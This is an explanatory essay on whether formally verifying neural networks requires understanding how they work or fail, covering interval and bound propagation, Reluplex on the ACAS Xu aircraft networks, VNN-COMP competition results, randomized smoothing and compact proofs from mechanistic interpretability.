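# Does formal verification require knowing how failure happens? Verifying and understanding neural networks

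## What verifying and understanding a network mean

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property on every input in a stated set. Computer scientists developed it for ordinary software, such as compilers and sorting routines, and later applied it to neural networks. A neural network is a function built from layers of simple arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the data. No programmer writes the steps a trained network follows from input to output, and for large networks nobody can yet reconstruct those steps in full. So people who want to prove that a network never produces some dangerous output disagree about whether they must first know how the network works, how the danger would come about, or only what they want to rule out.

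### The form of the claim

A survey of the field by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, writes a verification claim as an implication: if an input x belongs to a set X, then the output f(x) belongs to a set Y. In terms of a property P that the outputs ought to have, the claim is

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad f(x) \text{ satisfies } P.$$

The specification is the exact definition of X and P. For an image classifier, X might be every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and P might be the condition that the correct label scores higher than every other label. The claim then covers every image in X, including many that no camera will ever take.

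Testing runs the network on a finite sample from X. One counterexample (an input in X whose output lacks P) refutes the claim, but a sample without any does not prove it, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the input space is effectively infinite and can't be checked in full. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a toy case. Let f(x) = x, let X be the numbers within 0.1 of 1, and let P require an output of at least 1. Then x = 0.99 is a counterexample, and testing would quickly find one like it because half the permitted inputs fail. If the threshold is lowered to 0.9000000002, only one permitted input in a billion fails, and a million random draws will miss all the failures about 99.9 percent of the time. A method that reasons about the whole interval finds the second failure as easily as the first.

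### Soundness, completeness and access

A verifier is sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does, and complete if it can prove every property that holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Liu and colleagues describe many methods that are sound but incomplete because they gain speed by computing a set of possible outputs that is larger than the real one.

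Suppose a network has two hidden units that both copy a non-negative input x, and its output is one unit minus the other. The output is always 0. Interval arithmetic pushes a lower and an upper bound through each layer. For x between 0 and 1, it bounds each unit between 0 and 1, and therefore the output between −1 and 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that the output stays below 0.5, because interval arithmetic doesn't keep track of the fact that the two units are always equal.

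There are two ways to finish the proof. If someone notices that the units agree, the proof takes one line. A program can also do it without anyone noticing this, by cutting the range of x into three pieces, each no wider than 0.4, and running interval arithmetic on each. This bounds the output within 0.4 of zero every time. But with n inputs, cutting each range in three makes 3ⁿ boxes. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that recent verifiers scale much better than earlier ones, but the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Much of the disagreement about understanding is over whether large networks can be verified in practice without someone noticing this kind of structure.

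A verification algorithm can be sound in theory while the software that implements it has bugs. Developers usually check verifiers against one another, but this does not help when one verifier claims a proof and none of the others can find a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) therefore supplies test problems with planted counterexamples, so any claimed proof for one of these problems must be wrong. Some verifiers produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a separate program can check.

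Interval arithmetic needs the weights of every layer, so this kind of verification requires white-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as full access to the system, including its weights, its activations (the values inside it as it runs) and the ability to train it further. With black-box access, an auditor can only choose inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access covers the many levels of access in between. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and that their methods are therefore unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, such as backdoors.

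They put training data, source code and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, but *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data and pipeline as part of white-box access. The narrower definition of white-box access suits the dispute about verification better, since one side claims that the weights are enough for verification without any knowledge of where they came from.

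### What counts as failure, how a program works, how it breaks

A person can know what would count as a failure without knowing how a program succeeds, and even someone who knows how it succeeds may not know how it would fail. The sorting routine TimSort shows that these three kinds of knowledge are separate. Tim Peters designed it for Python in 2002, and it later became the default in Java and Android.

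It is easy to define failure for a sorting routine without describing how the routine sorts. *Modular Verification of Recursive Programs* (2009) gives a specification for Quicksort that requires the finished array to be in order and to be a permutation of the original. Without the permutation requirement, a routine that overwrote everything with zeros would pass. Both requirements apply to any other sorting routine, as does the further requirement that it finish without crashing.

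Explaining how TimSort succeeds takes longer. It scans the array for "runs", stretches already in order, keeps a stack of their lengths, and merges neighbouring runs until one is left. TimSort is designed to maintain an invariant, a condition that should hold again after every round. Each length on the stack should exceed the next one and also the sum of the next two. Lengths that obey this rule grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers, so a few dozen runs cover even an enormous array. Java's version therefore reserved 40 stack slots for its largest arrays.

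The failure occurred because the code checked the rule only at the top of the stack after adding a run. *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of runs with lengths 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30. The code merges 25 and 20 into 45, confirms that 80 exceeds 45 + 30 and that 45 exceeds 30, and stops. It doesn't check whether 120 exceeds 80 + 45, which it does not. An array built to exploit this can put more runs on the stack than the design allows for. With 67,108,864 elements, such an array needs 41 stack slots, and it crashed Java's TimSort.

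The team set out to prove the routine correct and had no suspicion about the stack. According to de Gouw and de Boer, they could not prove the invariant, and the failed proof led them to the bug. They then wrote a generator for inputs that trigger it. They did not need to know how the routine could fail before they started verifying it, because they learned this by trying to prove it correct.

They did need an account of how the routine works. "It never crashes" is a short property, but the team wrote more than 500 lines of specification to prove it for a repaired version, because the absence of crashes depends on the invariant. They proved only that the repaired routine terminates without an exception, not that its output is sorted.

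The repairs also drew on different knowledge. Most projects, including Python and Android, changed the code so that the invariant holds. The maintainers of OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, instead enlarged the array, based on a pen-and-paper analysis of the worst case. That analysis shows how the routine fails but doesn't correctly explain why it otherwise works, and de Gouw and colleagues said they did not know how to state a correct invariant for the code in that form. A year later, *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (Auger, Jugé and colleagues, 2018) reported a bug in the Java implementation that could make sorting fail partway through.

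People trying to verify a trained network are usually worse off than the TimSort team. They may be able to say what counts as failure, but the network has no code comments and no intended invariant to test. Paul Christiano, who directs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that because nobody understands why a network works, nobody knows which changes to its inputs might make it stop working. TimSort gives his view some support, because once the team had the invariant in writing, they soon found a way to break it.

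### Three senses of understanding

People who want to "understand" a network can mean at least three things by it.

- A person can tell the story of the computation. This is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes as reverse engineering networks into human-understandable algorithms and concepts.
- The description is much shorter than a list of cases. Gross, in the talk *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes the size of a formal proof as a measure of how detailed an understanding is.
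- An algorithm can use the description to answer questions about the network, whether or not any person can follow it.

TimSort's invariant, once the code respects it, qualifies on every count. A programmer can read it, it replaces a check of every possible array, and the team's proof software could work with it. For a network with billions of weights these may well separate. A description could be far shorter than the list of cases, and perfectly usable by a machine, and still run to more pages than anyone could read. (Philosophers of mathematics have a related dispute, over whether a proof can convince without explaining.)

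### Verification and transparency

Alignment researchers have compared verification with transparency, meaning tools that make it clear how a system works. In verification, a user states a proposition and then tries to prove or disprove it. Transparency tools produce an artefact, such as published source code or a display of what a neuron responds to, that makes many propositions easier to prove. The user does not need to have any of them in mind at the start. Looking at the artefact suggests a small claim and checking that claim suggests another, so the user alternates between specifying and proving.

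A type signature in a programming language helps with both verification and understanding. It declares what kind of data a function takes and returns. The compiler uses it to prove that certain errors cannot occur, such as dividing one piece of text by another, and a human reader uses it to see what the function is for. But type checkers also reject some harmless programs. For example, a program might divide text by text only if an open-ended search finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. If the hypothesis is true, the division never runs, but a type checker rejects the program anyway. Programmers accept this incompleteness because they can do without most of the programs it rules out.

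One commenter concluded that more transparency makes verification easier, and that stronger verification removes the need for more transparency. The first claim fits TimSort well, but the second seems right only for propositions that somebody has already stated. With a perfect verifier, the TimSort team could have learned immediately whether the routine could crash, but not what else to check. That hardly matters for a sorting routine, whose whole specification fits in three lines, but it could matter a great deal for a network whose dangerous outputs nobody can list.

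Four positions on what a proof about a network requires follow from these distinctions.

- **A specification and the weights are enough.** The algorithms that Liu and colleagues survey work this way: they take a network, an input set and an output set, and ask for no account of how the network computes anything.
- **One must understand how the network works.** Support for this comes from Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, who found preliminary evidence, on one-layer networks doing a toy task, that such understanding shortens proofs.
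- **One must see how a failure would arise.** On this view nobody can write an adequate specification, or trust a proof of one, without some picture of the route by which the network would come to do the forbidden thing.
- **The understanding need not be human.** In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the group keeps the demand for an explanation but wants a mathematical one that algorithms can find and use, and it gives up strict proof for estimates that stay open to revision.

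## The view that a specification and the weights are enough

A successful proof shows that no input in the stated set can make the network produce the forbidden output. This holds whether the failure would have come from an odd correlation in the training data, a trigger somebody planted, or a cause nobody has thought of. A tester has to decide where to look, usually based on some idea of how a failure would happen. People who think that a specification and the weights are enough want to stop depending on such ideas.

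Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Reluplex* that people need automatic verification because a large network's structure is incomprehensible to humans, so nobody can reason about it by hand. On this argument, not knowing how a network works is a reason to verify it.

### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

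$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The property to prove is that y is never below −0.5.

Interval arithmetic fails here. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the largest h₂ from the smallest h₁ gives −1, and the method proves only that y lies between −1 and 2.

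Now split the inputs into two cases by the sign of x₁ − x₂.

- If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.
- If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₂ = 0, and y = h₁, which is also at least 0.

So y is at least 0 on every permitted input, which is more than the property requires. The split helps only because the calculation keeps y as a formula in the inputs. In the first case, the separate ranges for h₁ and h₂ are still 0 to 2 and 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic would fail again.

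The proof doesn't describe how y might fall below −0.5 or what the network is for. Nobody has to ask, for example, whether a large x₁ and a small x₂ would let h₂ outgrow h₁. The proof does use one fact about how the network computes, that the output is a linear function of the inputs once the sign of x₁ − x₂ is fixed. But every ReLU network becomes linear once the state of each ReLU is fixed, so a program can use this fact without anyone studying the particular network.

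TimSort loops, and the number of rounds depends on the array, so the team needed an invariant that held after any number of rounds. An ordinary feed-forward network has a fixed number of layers and no loops. With n ReLUs there are at most 2ⁿ cases, and a program can in principle go through them all, although for 300 ReLUs 2ⁿ is about 10⁹⁰.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested their algorithm on networks of exactly that size. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a problem for certified avionics hardware. They tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds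 of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out a fault between the simulated points.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. A ReLU is not linear, so Reluplex treats its input and output as separate variables whose values can temporarily violate the ReLU function. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for an input x between 0 and 1, and we want to know whether its output can reach 0.5. The search starts with every variable at 0. It raises the network's output to 0.5 by raising the first ReLU's output to 0.5, while that ReLU's input is still 0. It then fixes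 the mismatch by raising the input to 0.5, which also sets x to 0.5. All the constraints are now satisfied, so the search has shown that the output can reach 0.5 without considering any cases.

The program checks a safety property by searching in this way for an input that violates it. When it has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU is active and one where it outputs 0. If every case ends in a contradiction, no violating input exists. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

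They checked ten properties. One states that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on four, taking about 110 hours in total. Two others state that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for 42 networks, taking about eight hours for the first and three and a half for the second. It ran out of time on a property about strong turns. Earlier dedicated tools had verified networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

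Two of the properties turned out to be false, and the team handled them differently. The eighth property required a single network to answer either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was "weak left". After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. Simulations had shown the same kind of discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The second property was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. It failed on 35 networks, but the team later decided that this was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. Knowledge of a cause therefore entered the work only after the verifier had found the violations, and the team used it to decide whether the specification had been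 too strict.

### The worst case

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete. Their argument turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause names three conditions, at least one of which must hold, and the task is to satisfy all the clauses together. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, two layers of a network can compute

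$$c = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which is 1 if any condition holds and 0 if none does. The last layer adds up these values. With n clauses, the output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution, and a few extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that quickly settled "the output never reaches n" for every network would also quickly solve every such puzzle, and nobody knows a way to do that.

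This counts against the hope of a fast general verifier, but it doesn't favour those who ask for understanding first. A counterexample is easy to check, since anyone can run the network on it. A proof that none exists may have to be enormous. If a widely believed conjecture of complexity theory is right (that NP and coNP differ), some true properties of some networks have no short proof at all, however well anyone understands them. Insight can only help where a network has structure to exploit, and whether trained networks have enough of it is an empirical matter. (The next view rests partly on experiments in which interpretation shortened proofs.)

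### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The leading verifiers no longer work as Reluplex did. Interval arithmetic passes a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value to the next layer as two numbers. Linear bound propagation instead passes each bound as a linear formula in the inputs, so the program can add and subtract the formulas while keeping track of which inputs they share.

In the worked example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The input of the other ReLU, z = x₁ − x₂, can have either sign. But between −1 and 1 the straight line (z + 1)/2 always lies on or above ReLU(z), so h₂ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Therefore

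$$y \ \ge\ (x_1 + x_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2 + 1) \ =\ \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{3}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \ \ge\ -\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

That is just enough to prove the property without any split. If the property had been that y is at least −0.1, it would still be true, but the bound would be too loose to prove it. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes another bounding method with the same weakness.

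Branch and bound handles cases where the initial bound is too loose. The program bounds the whole input set and stops if that proves the property. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, either on a ReLU whose sign is still undetermined or by cutting an input range, and bounds each piece. It discards the pieces it can prove and keeps splitting the rest until none remain, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out. For the stricter property, a single split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ makes both pieces exact and raises the bound to 0.

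α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, is the best-known verifier of this kind. The α stands for the adjustable slope of the line that bounds a ReLU from below when the sign of its input is uncertain. Any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 is a valid lower bound, and the program tunes the slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. The β refers to a method for including the conditions of each split in the bounds. Graphics processors can handle the pieces in large batches, which Reluplex's chain of small repairs did not allow.

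### What current verifiers handle

Verification researchers have held an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. ACAS Xu is still among the test problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds each, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days.

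α,β-CROWN won in 2025, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. It won again in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples on the 3,373 questions of the main track, or about 94 percent. The rise between the years doesn't measure progress, because the set of problems grew.

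SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal 2026 entry, gives a rough idea of how much branching contributes. It runs a standard search for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds, without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which may explain some of the difference from the winner.

The networks in the 2026 competition varied enormously in size:

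| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| Image generators joined to a checking network | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 |
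| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 |

As the table shows, nearly a third of the questions behind the 94 percent concern sentence classifiers with 4,000 parameters, and only 18 concern the largest network. The total for the winner, α,β-CROWN, does not show how many of those 18 it answered. However, 400 questions concern the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers, which have a few million parameters. α,β-CROWN failed on 209 questions altogether, so it must have answered at least 191 of these 400 correctly.

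A separate test in the 2026 report gave less encouraging results. It ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers whose training was designed to make them provably robust, using 10,000 test images for each classifier and allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time, which amounts to about 35 days of computing without an answer. The timeout rate was 14 percent for a wide network with pixel changes of up to 2/255, but about 1 percent for a network of the same type with changes of up to 8/255.

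Much of the success of verification has come from choosing networks that suit it. Networks can be trained for provable robustness because simple bounds are quick to compute and respond smoothly to changes in the weights. As Kohli and colleagues explain, training can therefore improve the bounds while fitting the data. But it also makes the networks less accurate. Those trained for changes of up to 8/255 classify fewer than 58 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the verifier could certify only about 35 percent.

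### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most of these proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but a computer runs it in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each step. The order of the steps can therefore change the result. With seven digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000,000 twice gives 1,000,000, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 1,000,001. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing Python programs, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that a verifier's conclusions are irrelevant if it treats floating-point numbers as real numbers.

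Rounding can cause errors in two places, one of which is the verifier itself. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed, since verifying a large network can require millions of steps. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt their equations when it passed a threshold. They acknowledged that this raised confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness.

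The other place is the running network. In 2025 the VNN-COMP organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. Allowing a small tolerance doesn't solve the problem, because a property can be true as stated and false once its limits are loosened, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right. For 2026 the organisers fixed the software that runs the network and required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. Ladner and colleagues say this makes borderline cases reproducible but can't make the answer independent of the implementation.

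"Irrelevant" seems too strong to me when a proof is known to have a wide margin. In the worked example, the true minimum of y is 0 and the property requires only −0.5, so ordinary rounding could not produce a violation. The objection is reasonable when the margin is thin, or when errors build up over many layers and nobody has bounded them. Some tools do bound them. For example, PyRAT, a French verifier that came third in both years, keeps its results sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

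The main safeguard against errors inside the verifier is to make it produce a certificate. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this for verifiers built on the simplex method. The certificate records the splits and, for each final case, how to combine the inequalities into a contradiction. For the worked example, it would have two cases. In the first, y = 2x₂, and doubling x₂ ≥ 0 gives y ≥ 0, which contradicts y < −0.5. In the second, y = x₁ + x₂, and adding x₁ ≥ 0 to x₂ ≥ 0 gives the same contradiction. A short program can check these sums in exact fractions, so nobody has to trust the verifier that found them.

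Such checks are increasingly needed. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, is a verifier that a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it, but comparing tools with one another can miss a false proof. Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal. Even if proofs were compulsory, a certificate about the real-number network would not cover rounding errors in the deployed network, which need a separate analysis.

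### Networks with billions of parameters

Hatfield-Dodds's other technical objection is that even a very small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far larger than anything formal tools can usefully verify. The 2026 competition results support this. A model with three billion parameters would be about 22 times the size of the largest network entered, and about 800 times the size of the largest for which the published totals prove there were any answers.

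The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty, however. The image generators in the table have up to 68 million, but only five inputs vary, so a verifier can divide the input space directly. The number of ReLUs that can be either active or inactive within the region under study matters more. A benchmark called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs change state while the function it computes stays the same, and this makes the same property harder to prove. The size of the region matters too. In one of the robustness tests on ACAS Xu, Reluplex took 6 seconds to rule out a change of advice within a distance of 0.01 and about four hours to do so within 0.1.

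None of this makes it possible to verify a large language model, because its inputs vary in thousands of dimensions and the properties people care about cover far more than a small neighbourhood. One could instead verify a small component around the large model. One suggestion, made with the sentence-classifier benchmark, is to use verified classifiers as filters for larger language systems. In the benchmark, a language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier proves that a small network correctly classifies every point in a box of such lists. The proof does not cover the conversion, so a harmless-looking rewording could land outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

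### A guarantee from queries alone

Another way around the problem of size is to query the network without using its weights. Queries normally cannot prove anything about an unmodified network. SobolBox, a competition entry that treats networks as black boxes, found 355 counterexamples in 2026, and its developer describes its claims that no counterexample exists as high-confidence but unsound. Randomized smoothing gets a guarantee from queries by changing the classifier.

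Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) set out the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Take any classifier f and an input x. Add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x, ask f for a label, and repeat many times. The smoothed classifier returns the label that f gives most often. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of that label, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label at every point within a distance

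$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, and distance means ordinary straight-line distance over all the coordinates together.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. If the input moves by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the probability of label A falls fastest if the boundary of its region is a flat surface at right angles to the movement. In that case it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), while the probability of the rival label rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). These two values are equal when r = R, so at any smaller distance label A is still more probable than its rival, whatever the internal workings of f.

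With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, scaled here from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 2/255 moves the image about 0.43, well inside this radius, while a change of 8/255 moves it about 1.74, outside the radius.

Cohen and colleagues certified an ImageNet classifier in this way, with 49 percent accuracy against changes to the image of length up to 0.5. Such networks have tens of millions of parameters, but their size hardly limits the method, which only has to run the network.

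The guarantee is weaker than a proof in one respect, because the probabilities are estimated from samples. If 688 noisy copies in a row receive the same label, we can be 99.9 percent confident that p_A is at least 0.99, which leaves up to one chance in a thousand of issuing a mistaken certificate. The number of copies needed also grows quickly with the radius. Even if 100,000 copies all agree, the radius at that level of confidence is only about 3.8σ, and doubling it would take hundreds of trillions of copies.

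The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't protect anyone who certifies that version and then runs f on its own. This makes randomized smoothing slightly awkward evidence for the view that nobody needs to understand anything. Certification doesn't require understanding f, but people understand very well why averaging over noise makes the smoothed classifier stable, and they designed it for that reason.

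### Certificates before causes

Researchers developed most of these methods in response to adversarial examples, inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network misclassify them. Kohli and colleagues show a photograph of a sloth that a network recognises with more than 99 percent confidence. Changing each pixel value by at most 0.0078, too little for a person to see, makes the network label it a race car with equal confidence.

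Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in 2013, and researchers have disputed their cause since then. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that they exist because networks behave too much like linear functions in a space with very many dimensions. When a unit adds up many weighted inputs, a slight change to each input in the direction of its weight can produce a large change in the sum. With 150,528 inputs, weights averaging 0.01 in size and changes of 0.0078, the sum moves by almost 12.

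Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave a different account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They made small changes to training images so that a network would assign each to a different class, then relabelled each image with that class. To a person, the whole data set looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it classified unaltered test images far better than chance. They concluded that the changes contain patterns that predict the class but that people don't notice. Preetum Nakkiran replied the same year with adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing useful, which suggests that at least some adversarial examples are bugs.

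Researchers were able to prove robustness without settling this question. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved it for regions around particular ACAS Xu inputs, and Cohen and colleagues published their smoothing theorem a few months before the "features" paper appeared. Both kinds of certificate hold whichever account is right.

Defences that relied on resisting particular attacks did worse. According to Kohli and colleagues, many networks that looked robust against weak attacks had essentially 0 percent accuracy against stronger ones. The networks' developers had tested them against the attacks they knew about. A theory of the cause still helped people find failures, since the linearity account led directly to a fast way of making adversarial examples, which people then used in training.

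This history is good evidence that a proof doesn't require knowing the cause of a failure, but weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen. Researchers knew to specify robustness to small changes because they had already seen the altered images. Whether that property captures the failures that matter most is a separate dispute.

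## The view that one must understand how the network works

An automatic verifier divides a problem into cases until each one is easy, but a large network can require too many cases to check in the time available. Some researchers expect any proof that ignores what the particular network has learned to have this problem. They think a proof can be short only if it uses some regularity in the network's computation, which someone has to find by analyzing the network's internals. This view calls for an explanation of how the network succeeds, not of how it would fail.

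The main evidence is an experiment by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They point out that two networks with the same architecture and performance can have quite different weights, so a proof that relies on the architecture alone has to allow for many things that a particular network never does. They worked out the algorithm a small trained network uses, wrote proofs that relied on it to different degrees, and compared the lengths of the proofs.

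### The Max-of-4 networks

The task is to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The network is a one-layer transformer with a single attention head; transformers are the type of network behind current language models. It has 8,320 weights, fewer than a single ACAS Xu network has. The team trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5 percent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. On average, the copies answer 99.92 percent of all lists correctly.

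An attention head gives each number in the list a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines information from each number in those proportions. The team split the computation into three paths: one sets the attention weights, another determines what the head passes on from each number it attends to, and the third runs directly from the last number to the output.

The network's algorithm is simple. It attends exponentially more to larger numbers and then copies what it attends to. Each step up in value multiplies the attention by about 3.44, so 40 gets nearly 12 times the attention of 38. In a list with one 40 and three 38s, about 80 percent of the attention goes to the 40. With three 39s instead, the 40 gets only about 53 percent, so near-ties are the hard cases. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest of four random numbers is that small in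 only about 0.01 percent of lists. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Deleting the part of the attention score that depends on position changed average accuracy from 99.92 to 99.93 percent.

### From brute force to shorter proofs

Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument, written only once, shows that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this type. Running the program on one network's weights then gives a lower bound on that network's accuracy. The researchers' interpretation of the network guides the program's design, but the bound holds even if the interpretation is wrong, though it will be lower. The team measured proof length by counting the arithmetic operations in the run.

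The brute-force proof runs the network on every list. It gives the exact accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

The cubic proof needs far fewer cases. In the list 12, 40, 25, 31, for example, each number pushes the output towards or away from a particular wrong answer, and attention adds up the pushes. If the largest number (40) and the last (31) stay fixed, the total is worst when the other two places both hold whichever of 12 and 25 does more harm. So if the network is right about 12, 40, 12, 31 and about 25, 40, 25, 31, it is also right about the original list. The program therefore only needs to check lists with at most three different values (the largest, the last and one other), and there are at most 64³, or 262,144, such combinations. It assumes the least favourable order for each, which weakens the result only slightly because the order has so little effect.

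Sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three values. Since attention rises steeply with size, numbers well below the largest have little influence, so the program treats them all as if they were the most harmful of the group. If a list contains a number too close to the largest, the program counts the list as wrong without analysing it further. For the direct path, it separately finds the most harmful contribution that any last number could make and uses that value every time.

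Adding up separate worst cases can give a bound far below the true minimum. Suppose a total has two parts, one roughly equal to y and the other roughly equal to −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 63. The total is always about 0, but minimising each part separately gives about −63, because it uses y = 0 in the first part and y = 63 in the second. Interval arithmetic has the same problem because it ignores the fact that different terms share inputs. The team used what they call the "mean+diff trick", which moves the average dependence on y from one part to the other before minimising. This alone doubled the certified accuracy of the sub-cubic proof.

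They tried 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with operations and unexplained dimensions rounded to powers of 2.

| Proof | Certified accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
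| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, attention scores simplified | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, attention scores simplified further | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. Going from cubic to sub-cubic reduces the operations only by another factor of 16 and loses 25 points. The proof in the last row checks the attention scores by a method whose operation count grows more slowly with the size of the network. But the number of operations needed to check the copying grows as fast as before, so the whole proof needs almost as many operations as the sub-cubic proof, and it certifies less than half as much.

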